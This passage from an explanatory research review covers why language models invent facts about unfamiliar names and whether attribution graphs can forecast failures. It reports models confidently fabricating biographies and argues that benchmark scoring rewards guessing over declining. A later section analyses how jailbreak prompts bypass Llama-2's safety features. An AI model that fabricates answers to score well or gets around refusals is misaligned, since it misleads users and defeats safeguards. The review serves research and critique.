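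When researchers controlled what they asked for, models made fewer errors in total on familiar subjects, as they did in Cheang and colleagues' study. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less well-known disorders. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 was more accurate about papers with more citations, and reproduced the details of those with more than roughly 1,000 citations almost word for word. However, the study's required output format did not allow the model to answer "I don't know", so it could not measure how often the model would have declined.

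*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) comes close to testing the forecast directly. It gives models a text that does not contain the answer, then asks the same questions about public figures and invented people. But the questions cover facts such as age and gender, which the models nearly always knew for the public figures, so the study tests whether models answer from memory rather than whether they invent facts.

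Researchers would also need a good measure of recognition. Page views may be a poor substitute, because Brzezinka found that familiarity scores from the activations of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models barely correlated with a name's popularity (0.11 at most). Asking the model is also unreliable. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna reported recognising 14% to 20% of the invented names.

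## Why do models also invent facts about names they have never seen?

The account of Haiku also predicts that a model will decline to answer when it doesn't recognise a name. This is easier to test than the prediction about familiar names, because researchers can make up names, and any specific answer about a made-up name is an invention. Some models decline most of the time, but others, including some that internally distinguish famous names from invented ones, answer nearly every question.

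### Questions about made-up subjects

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SyntHal, a benchmark covering 15 relations (kinds of fact), such as who runs a company or which country a landmark is in. Each relation has 200 made-up subjects. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only 5 of the 3,000 prompts.

The researchers asked four open chat models the questions and counted any specific answer as a hallucination. One model named "Golan Vekstein" as chief executive of Dalete Systems, a company that does not exist. Another answer placed Tedoso Hall, which also does not exist, in the United States.

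The main instruction told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which might discourage them from declining to answer. The researchers therefore repeated the test with no instruction, and with an instruction to say "I don't know" unless the model knew the answer. The table gives the average share of questions on which each model invented an answer.

| Model | Short phrase | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" |
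|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

Llama tends to decline when given no instruction, as the Haiku account predicts, but Qwen tends to answer when asked for a short phrase. Both models were asked about the same names, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain when a model declines. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, answered about 68% of the questions under the main instruction.

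The last column shows that all four models can decline, but it probably makes them look better than they are. This test used only made-up subjects, so a model that declined every question would also have scored zero.

### Predicting which questions get an invented answer

Each model also invented answers much more often for some relations than for others. Lu and colleagues suspected that this depends on how the model represents the relation. If one simple rule gives the correct country for almost any landmark, the model can apply it to a landmark it has never seen and get a plausible country. A person's father is harder to produce this way, because the answer depends on the individual.

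To measure this, they took real examples of each relation and recorded the model's activations for the subject ($s$, from a middle layer) and for the answer ($o$, from a late layer). For each relation $r$ they then looked for a single affine map, which multiplies $s$ by a fixed table of weights and adds a fixed list of numbers:

$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

They fitted the map on three quarters of the examples, with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, many different maps would have fitted those examples perfectly, because each list of activations is longer than the list of examples. The remaining $n$ examples gave the relation its linearity score:

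$$\Delta\cos = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\cos(\hat{o}_j, o_j) - \cos(s_j, o_j)\right]$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity. To use invented numbers, if a landmark's activations have a cosine of 0.05 with those of its country and the map raises this to 0.95, that example contributes 0.90 to the average. In the examples that Lu and colleagues give, the relation between landmarks and countries scores 0.94, and the relation between companies and chief executives scores 0.62.

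All four models invented more answers for relations with higher scores. The correlation was 0.58 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen, 0.66 for Gemma and 0.84 for Mistral. With only 15 relations, these figures are imprecise, and for Gemma the 95% interval ran from 0.19 to 0.95.

This comes closer to a forecast about unseen prompts than the Haiku experiments do. The score uses only real subjects, so a developer could calculate it before asking about any made-up ones, then rank the relations by how much they expect the model to invent. But Lu and colleagues reported a correlation across all 15 relations and did not make advance forecasts for new ones. The score is also the same for all 200 prompts in a relation, so a developer can't use it to predict which made-up company will get an invented chief executive.

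The result is also correlational. Nobody altered the linear structure inside a model to see whether it invented fewer facts, and something else, most obviously the number of possible answers, could make a relation both linear and easy to guess. There are only seven continents, for example, so a linear map that lands near "continent" is already close to the right answer, and a model can easily produce a plausible guess.

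Lu and colleagues checked this with several measures of how varied the real answers were. Linearity usually still helped explain the hallucination rates. The exception was the effective number of answers, a count that gives rare answers little weight. Together with the identity of the chat model, this count explained about 61% of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding linearity raised this to about 65%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Someone who estimated how many answers a question could plausibly have might therefore forecast hallucination rates almost as well, without access to the model's activations.

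Whichever explanation is right, the finding draws attention to the features that promote an answer. When Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport, features related to sports were promoting an answer, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them. If the features promoting an answer are stronger for some relations than for others, a model could invent facts about an unfamiliar name even when its "can't answer" features are working normally. Lu and colleagues did not trace any features, so this is a guess.

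### Models that recognise names but don't decline

A model might also not behave as forecast because it can't distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this on four models from the Polish Bielik family, ranging from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones for each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each prompt asked in Polish who or what the name was and requested a one-sentence answer.

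Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity of the MLP neurons was at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, one of the two measures is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If four neurons are equally active, each $p_i$ is 0.25 and the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is also 0.25. If only one is active, the IPR is 1. The other measure was the entropy of the same $p_i$, which is higher when activity is more spread out. Neither measure requires training a probe.

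The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and every group. Picking the best layer afterwards inflates such scores, but not enough to explain results this high. When Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels and picked the best layer again, 95% of the scores fell below about 0.72. The measures also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones at 0.97 or above, so the separation wasn't just due to invented names looking odd.

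Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each athlete from each model. The table compares these answers with how well the models' activations separated famous athletes from invented ones. An athlete counts as correct only if all five answers passed.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous or invented | Famous athletes correct, strict grading | Famous athletes correct, lenient grading | Refusals in 630 answers |
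|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 2 |

The strict grades are somewhat harsh because they also penalised answers that hit the length limit. Under both gradings, larger models were far more accurate about famous athletes, but even the smallest could distinguish famous names from invented ones. The ability to recognise a name therefore develops separately from the ability to recall facts about the person. The small models typically identified the athlete and then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

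Two thirds of the 2,520 answers were about obscure or invented athletes, yet the models declined only twice and hedged once. Bielik therefore has a clear internal signal of familiarity, but the signal does not control whether it refuses. In Gemma 2, familiarity also affected how strongly attention heads retrieved facts about a name, and Bielik may use its signal for something similar.

The request for a one-sentence answer could have made Bielik less likely to decline, and Brzezinka did not test Bielik without it. But Google's Gemma 4 12B often declined when given the same prompts. It declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones, compared with 7 of the 42 famous ones. Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model from the same family, did not decline all five times for any athlete, so even models from the same developer and generation can differ in how reliably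 they decline questions about unfamiliar names.

### What decides whether Gemma declines

In the follow-up study, Brzezinka used a finer scale of familiarity, sorting 1,200 real Polish names into ten bands by Wikipedia page views and adding 240 invented names. The familiarity score rose with page views in both Bielik and PLLuM, another model family trained heavily on Polish text. The average correlations were between 0.28 and 0.57.

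Extra training on Polish text seems to have produced much of this. The correlation was 0.28 for PLLuM 12B, compared with 0.10 for the model its developers started from. But neither PLLuM 12B nor Bielik 11B ever declined to answer in this study, even though their familiarity signals were more informative. Bielik 11B kept answering even about the least-viewed names, where only 6% of its answers were correct.

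Of the four models tested for refusals, only Gemma 4 12B declined, and familiarity only partly explained when it did. It declined 52% to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of the time for real cities, which also ranged from well known to obscure. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about people. If so, anyone who inferred from Gemma's refusals about obscure athletes that it declines whenever a name is unfamiliar would be badly wrong about villages.

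Among famous athletes, the familiarity measure identified the seven that Gemma declined to answer questions about with an AUROC of 0.96. Among obscure or invented athletes, its AUROC was only about 0.6, so it barely predicted which ones Gemma would decline. Activations in later layers did distinguish those cases, which suggests that refusal is determined later in the model and also depends on information besides familiarity.

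As described earlier, pushing Gemma's activations along a familiarity direction could still switch its refusals on or off. Random pushes of the same size ruined the text and never produced a refusal, so the effect doesn't come simply from disturbing the model. Brzezinka also found a separate refusal direction in a later layer. Pushing against it cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 36%, but pushing along it had no effect on refusals for famous ones.

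So changing the familiarity signal can control whether Gemma declines unfamiliar names, even though the signal barely predicts which ones it will decline. The bracket-judging models in the first section showed the same pattern. Nobody has tried the familiarity push on Bielik, PLLuM or Qwen3. If it made them decline, that would suggest the link between familiarity and refusal exists but is normally too weak to make them decline. If it didn't, their training may never have created that link.

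### The split across 36 models

A much larger survey suggests that differences like the one between Gemma and Bielik are common. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, built NameRank, a measure of how widely language models recognise a particular person or thing. They asked 36 models about 4,685 names. Each prompt gave the name with a short description, such as a job and employer, and told the model to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name.

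Some of the models often replied "unknown". Li and Shi call the rest "fluent hallucinators" because they never did so and always produced a confident-looking biography. Across all the models, 34% of the 128,349 replies that gave some kind of answer contained no specific fact that the grader could verify. Some of these replies only repeated the description in the prompt, so the share of outright inventions must be lower than 34%.

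An explicit invitation to say "unknown" had no effect on one group, which is surprising because a similar instruction worked well in SyntHal. The prompts may explain the difference. SyntHal asked for one fact about a name with no context, while Li and Shi supplied a job and a field and asked for up to 150 words. Such a description implies that the person exists and gives the model material for a biography.

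Li and Shi also included 45 invented names. The most capable models declined to give facts about almost all of them, and the made-up facts came mainly from smaller open models. In a separate test, Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two names they knew more about. When both names were invented, the models answered "neither" at least 95% of the time. When one name was invented and the model knew the other, it preferred the invented name or rated the two equal in only 1 of 684 comparisons.

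That is good evidence for the second forecast in these three models, although the prompt listed "neither" as an option. By contrast, the two recent models in *When the Text Is Silent* reported recognising some invented names. Behaviour alone can't show whether the models that decline do so through a circuit like Haiku's.

### Why guessing might be the normal outcome

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should expect models to guess unless something in their training prevents it. The argument covers both the initial training on text and the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

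A model in initial training learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Some facts in that data, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower bound on the resulting errors:

$$\text{rate of false statements} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of misjudging whether a statement is true}$$

The second rate comes from using the model to sort true statements from an equal number of false ones. If the model can only guess, that rate is close to one half and the bound is close to 1. For arbitrary facts, the paper shows that the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know", but it would then imitate the training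 text poorly.

Assistant training could correct this, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average and declining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would score $p - (1 - p)$ on average and would be better than declining only when $p$ was above one half.

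Developers want high evaluation scores, so they have a reason to build models that guess. This pressure is indirect, and OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

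The same reasoning offers another possible explanation for SyntHal. A guess at a landmark's continent will be right much more often than a guess at a chief executive's name. Training that rewarded correct answers would therefore reinforce guessing more for relations with few possible answers, and those relations also tend to be the linear ones. A model could learn this habit without using a linear map.

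The argument makes Bielik's behaviour less puzzling, since recognising a name does not lead a model to decline unless training rewards declining. But it applies to language models in general, so it doesn't explain why Gemma 4 12B declined and Gemma 4 E4B didn't. That difference depends on how developers trained each model, which the studies here did not examine.

### Checking for the circuit in another model

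The proposed circuit in Haiku needs a signal for familiar names, a default of declining to answer, and a connection that lets the signal switch the default off. Bielik has the signal but shows no sign of the default. A developer therefore can't assume from one production model's graph that another model, or even a smaller version of the same one, will decline to answer about unfamiliar names. The SyntHal results suggest checking again whenever the instructions change, since adding one sentence raised the share of answers Qwen invented from 27% to 87%.

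A developer could run that check without a graph by asking the model about a few dozen made-up people, companies and places, using the instructions its users will encounter, and counting how often it declines. The names should cover several kinds of subject and question, because Gemma's caution about people did not extend to cities. A graph could then help explain any failures the developer found.

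## Can the shape of a graph flag a failure automatically?

Reading attribution graphs by hand is too slow for screening many prompts. A program can work much faster if it ignores what the features mean and measures the graph's shape, for example by counting the features and checking how densely they connect. If failures produce a recognisable pattern in these measurements, a classifier could learn to spot it.

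Researchers have tried using graph shape to detect failures automatically on reasoning errors, computer code, answers based on documents or pictures, and jailbreaks. No published detector of this kind appears to target invented facts about people, such as those in the Karpathy case.

### A classifier for reasoning steps

The most thorough test comes from Meta. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, describe Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which judges each step in a model's chain of thought. They had Llama 3.1 8B evaluate true-or-false (Boolean) expressions, do arithmetic with several operations, and solve word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school maths questions. CRV then works in four stages:

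1. The researchers replace each MLP layer with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 can be active on a token.
2. They build and prune an attribution graph at the last token of each reasoning step.
3. They turn the graph into a fixed list of numbers. Some are overall measures, such as the number of active features and the model's confidence in its next token. Others describe how active and influential the nodes are. The rest describe the graph's shape, including how densely its nodes connect and how short the path is from the prompt to the output.
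4. A classifier made of many small decision trees learns to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using these numbers.

For the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, the researchers kept a label only when a larger model and a checking program agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number should count as correct.

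On artificial arithmetic problems, CRV reached an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best of ten other methods, which included confidence measures and trained probes. Its advantage was more modest on GSM8K's word problems, which are closer to what people ask, where the scores were 0.702 and 0.626. The GSM8K score also depends on the classifier, since logistic regression, a simpler one, reached 0.738 with the same inputs.

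CRV examines a step the model has already written, so it detects reasoning errors rather than predicting them. These errors may have little in common with a made-up citation.

Zhao and colleagues also tried something closer to a forecast, building graphs at the last token before each step began. The AUROC fell to 0.860 on arithmetic but was 0.703 on GSM8K, where seeing the finished step gave no advantage. The graph can therefore give some warning one step ahead. But the model must first read the question, and often write part of the solution, so a developer still couldn't tell in advance which questions would cause trouble.

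### How much does the shape matter?

To find out which numbers CRV relied on, Zhao and colleagues removed one group at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic.

| Numbers removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.925 |
| Shape of the graph | 0.909 |
| Overall measures | 0.896 |
| Activity and influence of nodes | 0.883 |

The shape of the graph mattered least. The groups probably overlap, so removing one may understate its contribution. Still, the classifier clearly doesn't depend mainly on how the features connect.

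The graph may not be necessary. A developer could run the transcoders to measure how active the features are in each layer, without tracing any influence between features. Zhao and colleagues did not test a classifier that used only these measurements, so it's unclear how much of CRV's accuracy comes from the tracing. The tracing also takes a lot of computing. They say CRV needs orders of magnitude more computing than methods that examine only outputs or activations, and they present it as a research instrument, not a practical checker.

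### Why a high AUROC can still mean many false alarms

Llama made few errors on these tasks. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, which greatly affects how useful the detector would be. Let $b$ be the share of steps that are wrong, $t$ the share of wrong steps that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of correct steps that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are right, called precision, is then

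$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Zhao and colleagues report that, for a detector set to catch 95% of errors, $f$ was 37.1% for arithmetic, 79.6% for GSM8K and 79.2% for the Boolean task. The table applies these rates to 10,000 steps of each kind.

| Task | Wrong steps | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 114 | 3,664 | 3.0% |
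| GSM8K | 660 | 627 | 7,436 | 7.8% |
| Boolean | 20 | 19 | 7,901 | 0.2% |

Even on arithmetic, where the detector's AUROC is 0.925, it would raise 32 false alarms for every error it caught. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 82 to 1, so wrongly flagging a moderate share of the correct steps produces far more false alarms than real detections. On GSM8K, the detector would flag about 81% of all steps, so someone checking the flagged steps would find errors only slightly more often than by checking steps at random.

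A developer who can accept missing more errors would get a smaller share of false alarms. Averaged over every share of errors the detector could be set to catch, its precision on arithmetic was about 29%, compared with 1.2% for guessing. The highest-scoring alarms are therefore much more reliable than the table suggests. CRV could help someone choose a few suspicious steps to examine, but using it to catch nearly all errors would take a lot of checking.

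### A pattern learned on one task rarely works on another

A classifier has to recognise errors unlike those it learned from to flag a new kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues tested whether CRV can do this by training it on one task and applying it to the others. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training data | Boolean test | Arithmetic test | GSM8K test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
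| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best method without a graph | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.570 on GSM8K, although those word problems consist largely of arithmetic. Two of the scores are below 0.5, so the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. Among the tests on a new task, the classifier beat the best method without a graph only when it was trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean expressions.

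Training one classifier on all three tasks restored most of the accuracy, so it can learn several patterns at once. This helps developers catch only the kinds of error for which they already have labelled examples.

The same problem appeared in computer code. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to lines of code written by Gemma 2 2B. Training and testing on the same language gave an AUROC of 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. When the training and test languages differed, the AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62, even though the programming tasks were equivalent.

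He and colleagues call this transfer robust because it beat a simple measure of the model's confidence, but that is generous for scores so close to guessing. They also compared their trained classifier only with methods that needed no training, so even the results within one language don't show that the graph caused the advantage.

### Repairing an error by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two mistakes. In the first, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), but multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. CRV flagged the step, and the step's graph contained a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, Llama added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147.

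In the second example, Llama had to work out −(5 + (4 × 9)) and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1, which gave the correct −41. He et al. also report that switching off one feature corrected a line in a search program that could have made the program loop forever.

These successful predictions show that a flagged graph can point to a useful place to intervene, but they are individual examples with no success rate. A last-layer multiplication feature acts almost directly on the output, so switching it off might stop Llama from writing a multiplication regardless of what caused the error. The repairs also don't test whether the statistics the classifier uses, such as graph density, have anything to do with what causes mistakes.

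### Graphs of false answers

Other detectors are more relevant to hallucination. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3 8B answering questions using documents found by a search. They combined all the features at each token into one node, so their graphs show how tokens influence each other.

Influence typically followed longer paths and spread across more tokens in the graphs of correct answers than in those of wrong answers, where it was concentrated on a few tokens. A classifier trained on these graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate than the model was when asked to judge its own answers.

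This comparison is fairly weak because a trained classifier has an advantage over a model that simply answers yes or no. Guo and colleagues also tested the classifier on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the test doesn't show how well it detects errors when they are rare.

They then tried to prevent mistakes by changing the model's attention. In early layers they strengthened attention between the words of the question and weakened attention to the documents, and in later layers they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions. However, they got the idea for these changes from analysing the same 667 questions, so we don't know whether the improvement would carry over to new ones.

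In the closest test on hallucinations, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) asked Gemma 3 4B questions about pictures and measured the graphs of 100 hallucinated answers and 50 correct ones. A classifier using five graph statistics reached an AUROC of 0.68.

The differences behind this score were small. Paths averaged 3.14 nodes for correct answers and 3.13 for hallucinations, and their two ends were an average of 70 tokens apart for correct answers and 64 for hallucinations. A random classifier used for comparison scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.5, which shows how much chance can affect results from 150 examples. Damianos and colleagues call the signal modest and the results preliminary.

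Graphs of other kinds also contain some information about hallucinations. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) used correlations between neurons and did better than classifiers that used only the text, but it doesn't claim to offer a competitive detector. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) measured the shape of attention graphs, which show how much each token draws on earlier ones. Its method beat earlier attention-based detectors on two collections of questions, but it doesn't trace features, so its success provides little evidence about attribution graphs.

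Sorting failures into types by the structure of their graphs appears even harder. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 57 failures at following instructions, writing code and solving maths problems, 23 of them with detailed attribution graphs. It found some regular patterns across layers, but no single measure divided the failures into clearly separate groups.

### Comparing a jailbreak with a harmless prompt

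In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 jailbreak prompts with a harmless one and measured how the graph changed between the two. They used the chat version of Llama-2 7B, and their graphs covered the first six of its 32 layers.

Their main measure is path rerouting. The strength of a path $p$ through a graph is the product of its edge weights $w_i$, and the rerouting of that path is its change in strength relative to the harmless prompt:

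$$A(p) = \prod_i w_i, \qquad R(p) = \frac{\left|A_{\text{jailbreak}}(p) - A_{\text{harmless}}(p)\right|}{A_{\text{harmless}}(p)}$$

The score for a pair is the average of $R(p)$ over the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph. For example, a path with two edges of weights 2.0 and 0.5 has a strength of 1.0. If the first weight falls to 0.8 in the jailbreak's graph, the strength falls to 0.4 and $R(p)$ is 0.6.

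Despite the name, the measure doesn't show where the computation went instead. The edges also connect only features at the same token, so a path can't show information moving from one token to another.

Four of the 30 jailbreaks succeeded, and success had a correlation of 0.46 with path rerouting. Success had no clear relationship with how much the two graphs overlapped, how many features weakened or how many new ones appeared.

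Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks bypass safety features without suppressing them. But their count of weakened features can't show what happened to the safety features, because it included every feature that lost more than half its activation, whether or not it was related to safety.

The correlation is also fragile. The researchers judged success from the first ten tokens of each reply, and one of the four replies they counted as successes began with the model describing itself as responsible and ethical. They say the reply went on to give technical content. If that reply had been counted as a refusal, the correlation would have been about 0.32 and no longer statistically significant.

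When they extended the graphs from six layers to 16, the correlation fell to 0.21, and the new scores barely correlated with the old ones for the same pairs (−0.06). They blame poor transcoders in layers 3 and 5 to 10, counting from zero. But the original graphs also included layers 3 and 5, whose transcoders captured only 21% and 44% of the variation they were supposed to reproduce.

Attempts to repair the failures did not work either. For each of the four successful jailbreaks, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three most active features that had newly appeared in its graph, but the model still did not refuse. They suggest that the effect is spread across many features, so removing a few makes no difference. That explanation doesn't fit one of the jailbreaks well, because its graph had only three new features, and switching off all of them did not restore the refusal. Something other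 than those features probably made this jailbreak work.

### How surprising is a perfect separation?

Eleven of the 30 prompts move from a harmless topic to a related harmful request. The four successful jailbreaks had rerouting scores between 0.88 and 1.49, and the seven failures scored between 0.12 and 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 sorts all 11 correctly.

If rerouting had nothing to do with success, any four of the 11 prompts would be equally likely to have the highest scores. The number of ways to choose four prompts from 11 is

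$$\binom{11}{4} = \frac{11 \times 10 \times 9 \times 8}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 330$$

So the chance that the four successes would have the four highest scores is 1 in 330, but this assumes that the researchers chose one measure, one direction and this group of prompts before seeing the results.

A perfect separation with the successes at the bottom would have been just as noticeable, so the chance of one in either direction is 2 in 330. Wagle and colleagues tested four measures, so the chance that at least one would separate the group perfectly in either direction could be as high as 8 in 330, or about 1 in 41.

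The choice of group weakens the result further. Sorting the prompts by keywords put only ten in this category, three of which succeeded, and the chance of perfectly separating those three from the other seven at random is 1 in 120. The researchers then added an eleventh prompt because its structure was similar. This may be reasonable, but they already knew that the prompt had succeeded and had the second-highest score. We can't fully correct for this choice, because nobody knows which other groups they would have considered if this one had not worked.

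The threshold adds no evidence beyond the fact that the two sets of scores don't overlap, since any number between 0.67 and 0.88 separates them perfectly. It also can't separate all 30 prompts. The average score across all the pairs was 0.641, with a standard deviation of 0.457, which is possible only if at least one failed jailbreak outside the group scored above 0.9, higher than the weakest success.

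A fair test would apply the same threshold to new prompts. Wagle and colleagues ran 500 more pairs, this time combining harmless and harmful prompts on unrelated topics, and 42 of the jailbreaks succeeded. But path rerouting was zero for every pair, so it couldn't distinguish the successes from the failures.

They explain that the calculation uses only paths that appear in both graphs, and that these pairs had none in common. This doesn't match their published formula, which would give a score of 1 to a path that disappears, because its strength has fallen to zero. In practice, the measure showed no change for pairs whose graphs had almost nothing in common.

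Wagle and colleagues treat this as a limit on where the method applies and say it needs a harmless prompt closely related to the jailbreak. A developer screening real conversations would have to write a related harmless prompt for every suspicious one, and the score would depend partly on which harmless prompt they chose.

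## What do attribution graphs leave out that a forecast would need?

The classifiers in the previous section could learn only from what the graphs contain, and a graph omits much of what happens inside a model. These omissions are a bigger problem for forecasting a failure than for explaining a known one, because a researcher who knows what went wrong can often search for the missing piece by hand, while a forecaster doesn't yet know what to search for.

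### One prompt and one token at a time

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of prompts. They call their published cases existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts, and warn that the sample is biased by what their tools can detect. They confirmed that Haiku can plan rhymes when writing poems, but found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either Haiku hadn't planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

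This limits how many failures a developer could foresee. If 20 new prompts will cause failures and graphs are as informative for them as for other prompts, about 15 of the 20 graphs will provide no useful insight.

Each graph also covers only one prompt and one output token. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several laboratories compare graphs to execution traces, which record a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To explain Haiku's delayed refusal, the researchers needed graphs at several points in the reply, and they could choose those points only after reading it.

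Comparing graphs from many prompts would help, but the same concept can appear as different features in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all 12. Features became even more specific as the transcoder grew. So if the "make a bomb" features from the traced jailbreak are inactive on a new prompt, a developer can't conclude that Haiku has missed the request, because other features may represent it.

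### Connections that hold across prompts

Ameisen and colleagues also studied global weights, the prompt-independent connections that appeared earlier in the analysis of Haiku's refusals. The simplest kind measures how well the output of a source feature $s$ matches the pattern that a later feature $t$ responds to:

$$V_{st} = \left(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

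With reliable global weights, a developer could list everything that can trigger or block a refusal without first choosing a prompt. Global weights worked fairly well for two-digit addition, where the researchers considered only features active on such sums.

Elsewhere they found most of the connections between features hard to understand. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Such a weight, called interference, doesn't affect what the model does. When they listed the largest weights of a feature for naming games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

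Their partial solution multiplies each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. If $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens, the adjusted weight is

$$V_{st}^{\text{adj}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

This adjustment removed many of the unrelated connections from the game feature's list, but it handles inhibition badly. If a known-answer feature inhibits a "can't answer" feature so strongly that the two are never active on the same token, then $a_s a_t$ is always zero, and so is the adjusted weight, however negative $V_{st}$ is. The adjustment can therefore hide the kind of connection that the account of Haiku's hallucination depends on. These weights also leave out influence that attention carries between tokens.

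### Features that stayed inactive

Graphs of single prompts show the features that promoted a bad answer, but leave out inactive features that could have prevented it. These include most of the refusal features in the jailbreak and the "can't answer" features in the Karpathy error.

Researchers narrow the search for important inactive features by comparing two prompts. With the questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, they could focus on features active for at least one of the names, instead of searching through tens of millions of inactive ones. But someone has to choose a revealing comparison, which is much easier after a failure than before it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would become active if one other feature were removed. Five months later, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues still listed how to find important suppressed features as an open question.

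### Explaining attention

Attribution graphs freeze the model's attention patterns, which for some prompts leaves out the main step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose the year the Second World War ended from three dates. The graph traced the answer "B" to features for text that follows a "B" option. It didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as the right date, so it wouldn't help predict which questions Haiku gets wrong. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

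It affects the jailbreak too, where removing the "new sentence" features prevented the refusal only when attention was free to change.

The method that Kamath and colleagues published in July 2025 fills in part of this gap. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which determines how much information it takes from there. The score depends on the residual stream at the current position, $x_q$, and at the earlier one, $x_k$. If both are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

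$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions of the features at the two positions, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's weight matrix. The approximation leaves out a constant term and an error term. Researchers can list the feature pairs that contributed most and calculate how much each head contributed to an edge in the graph.

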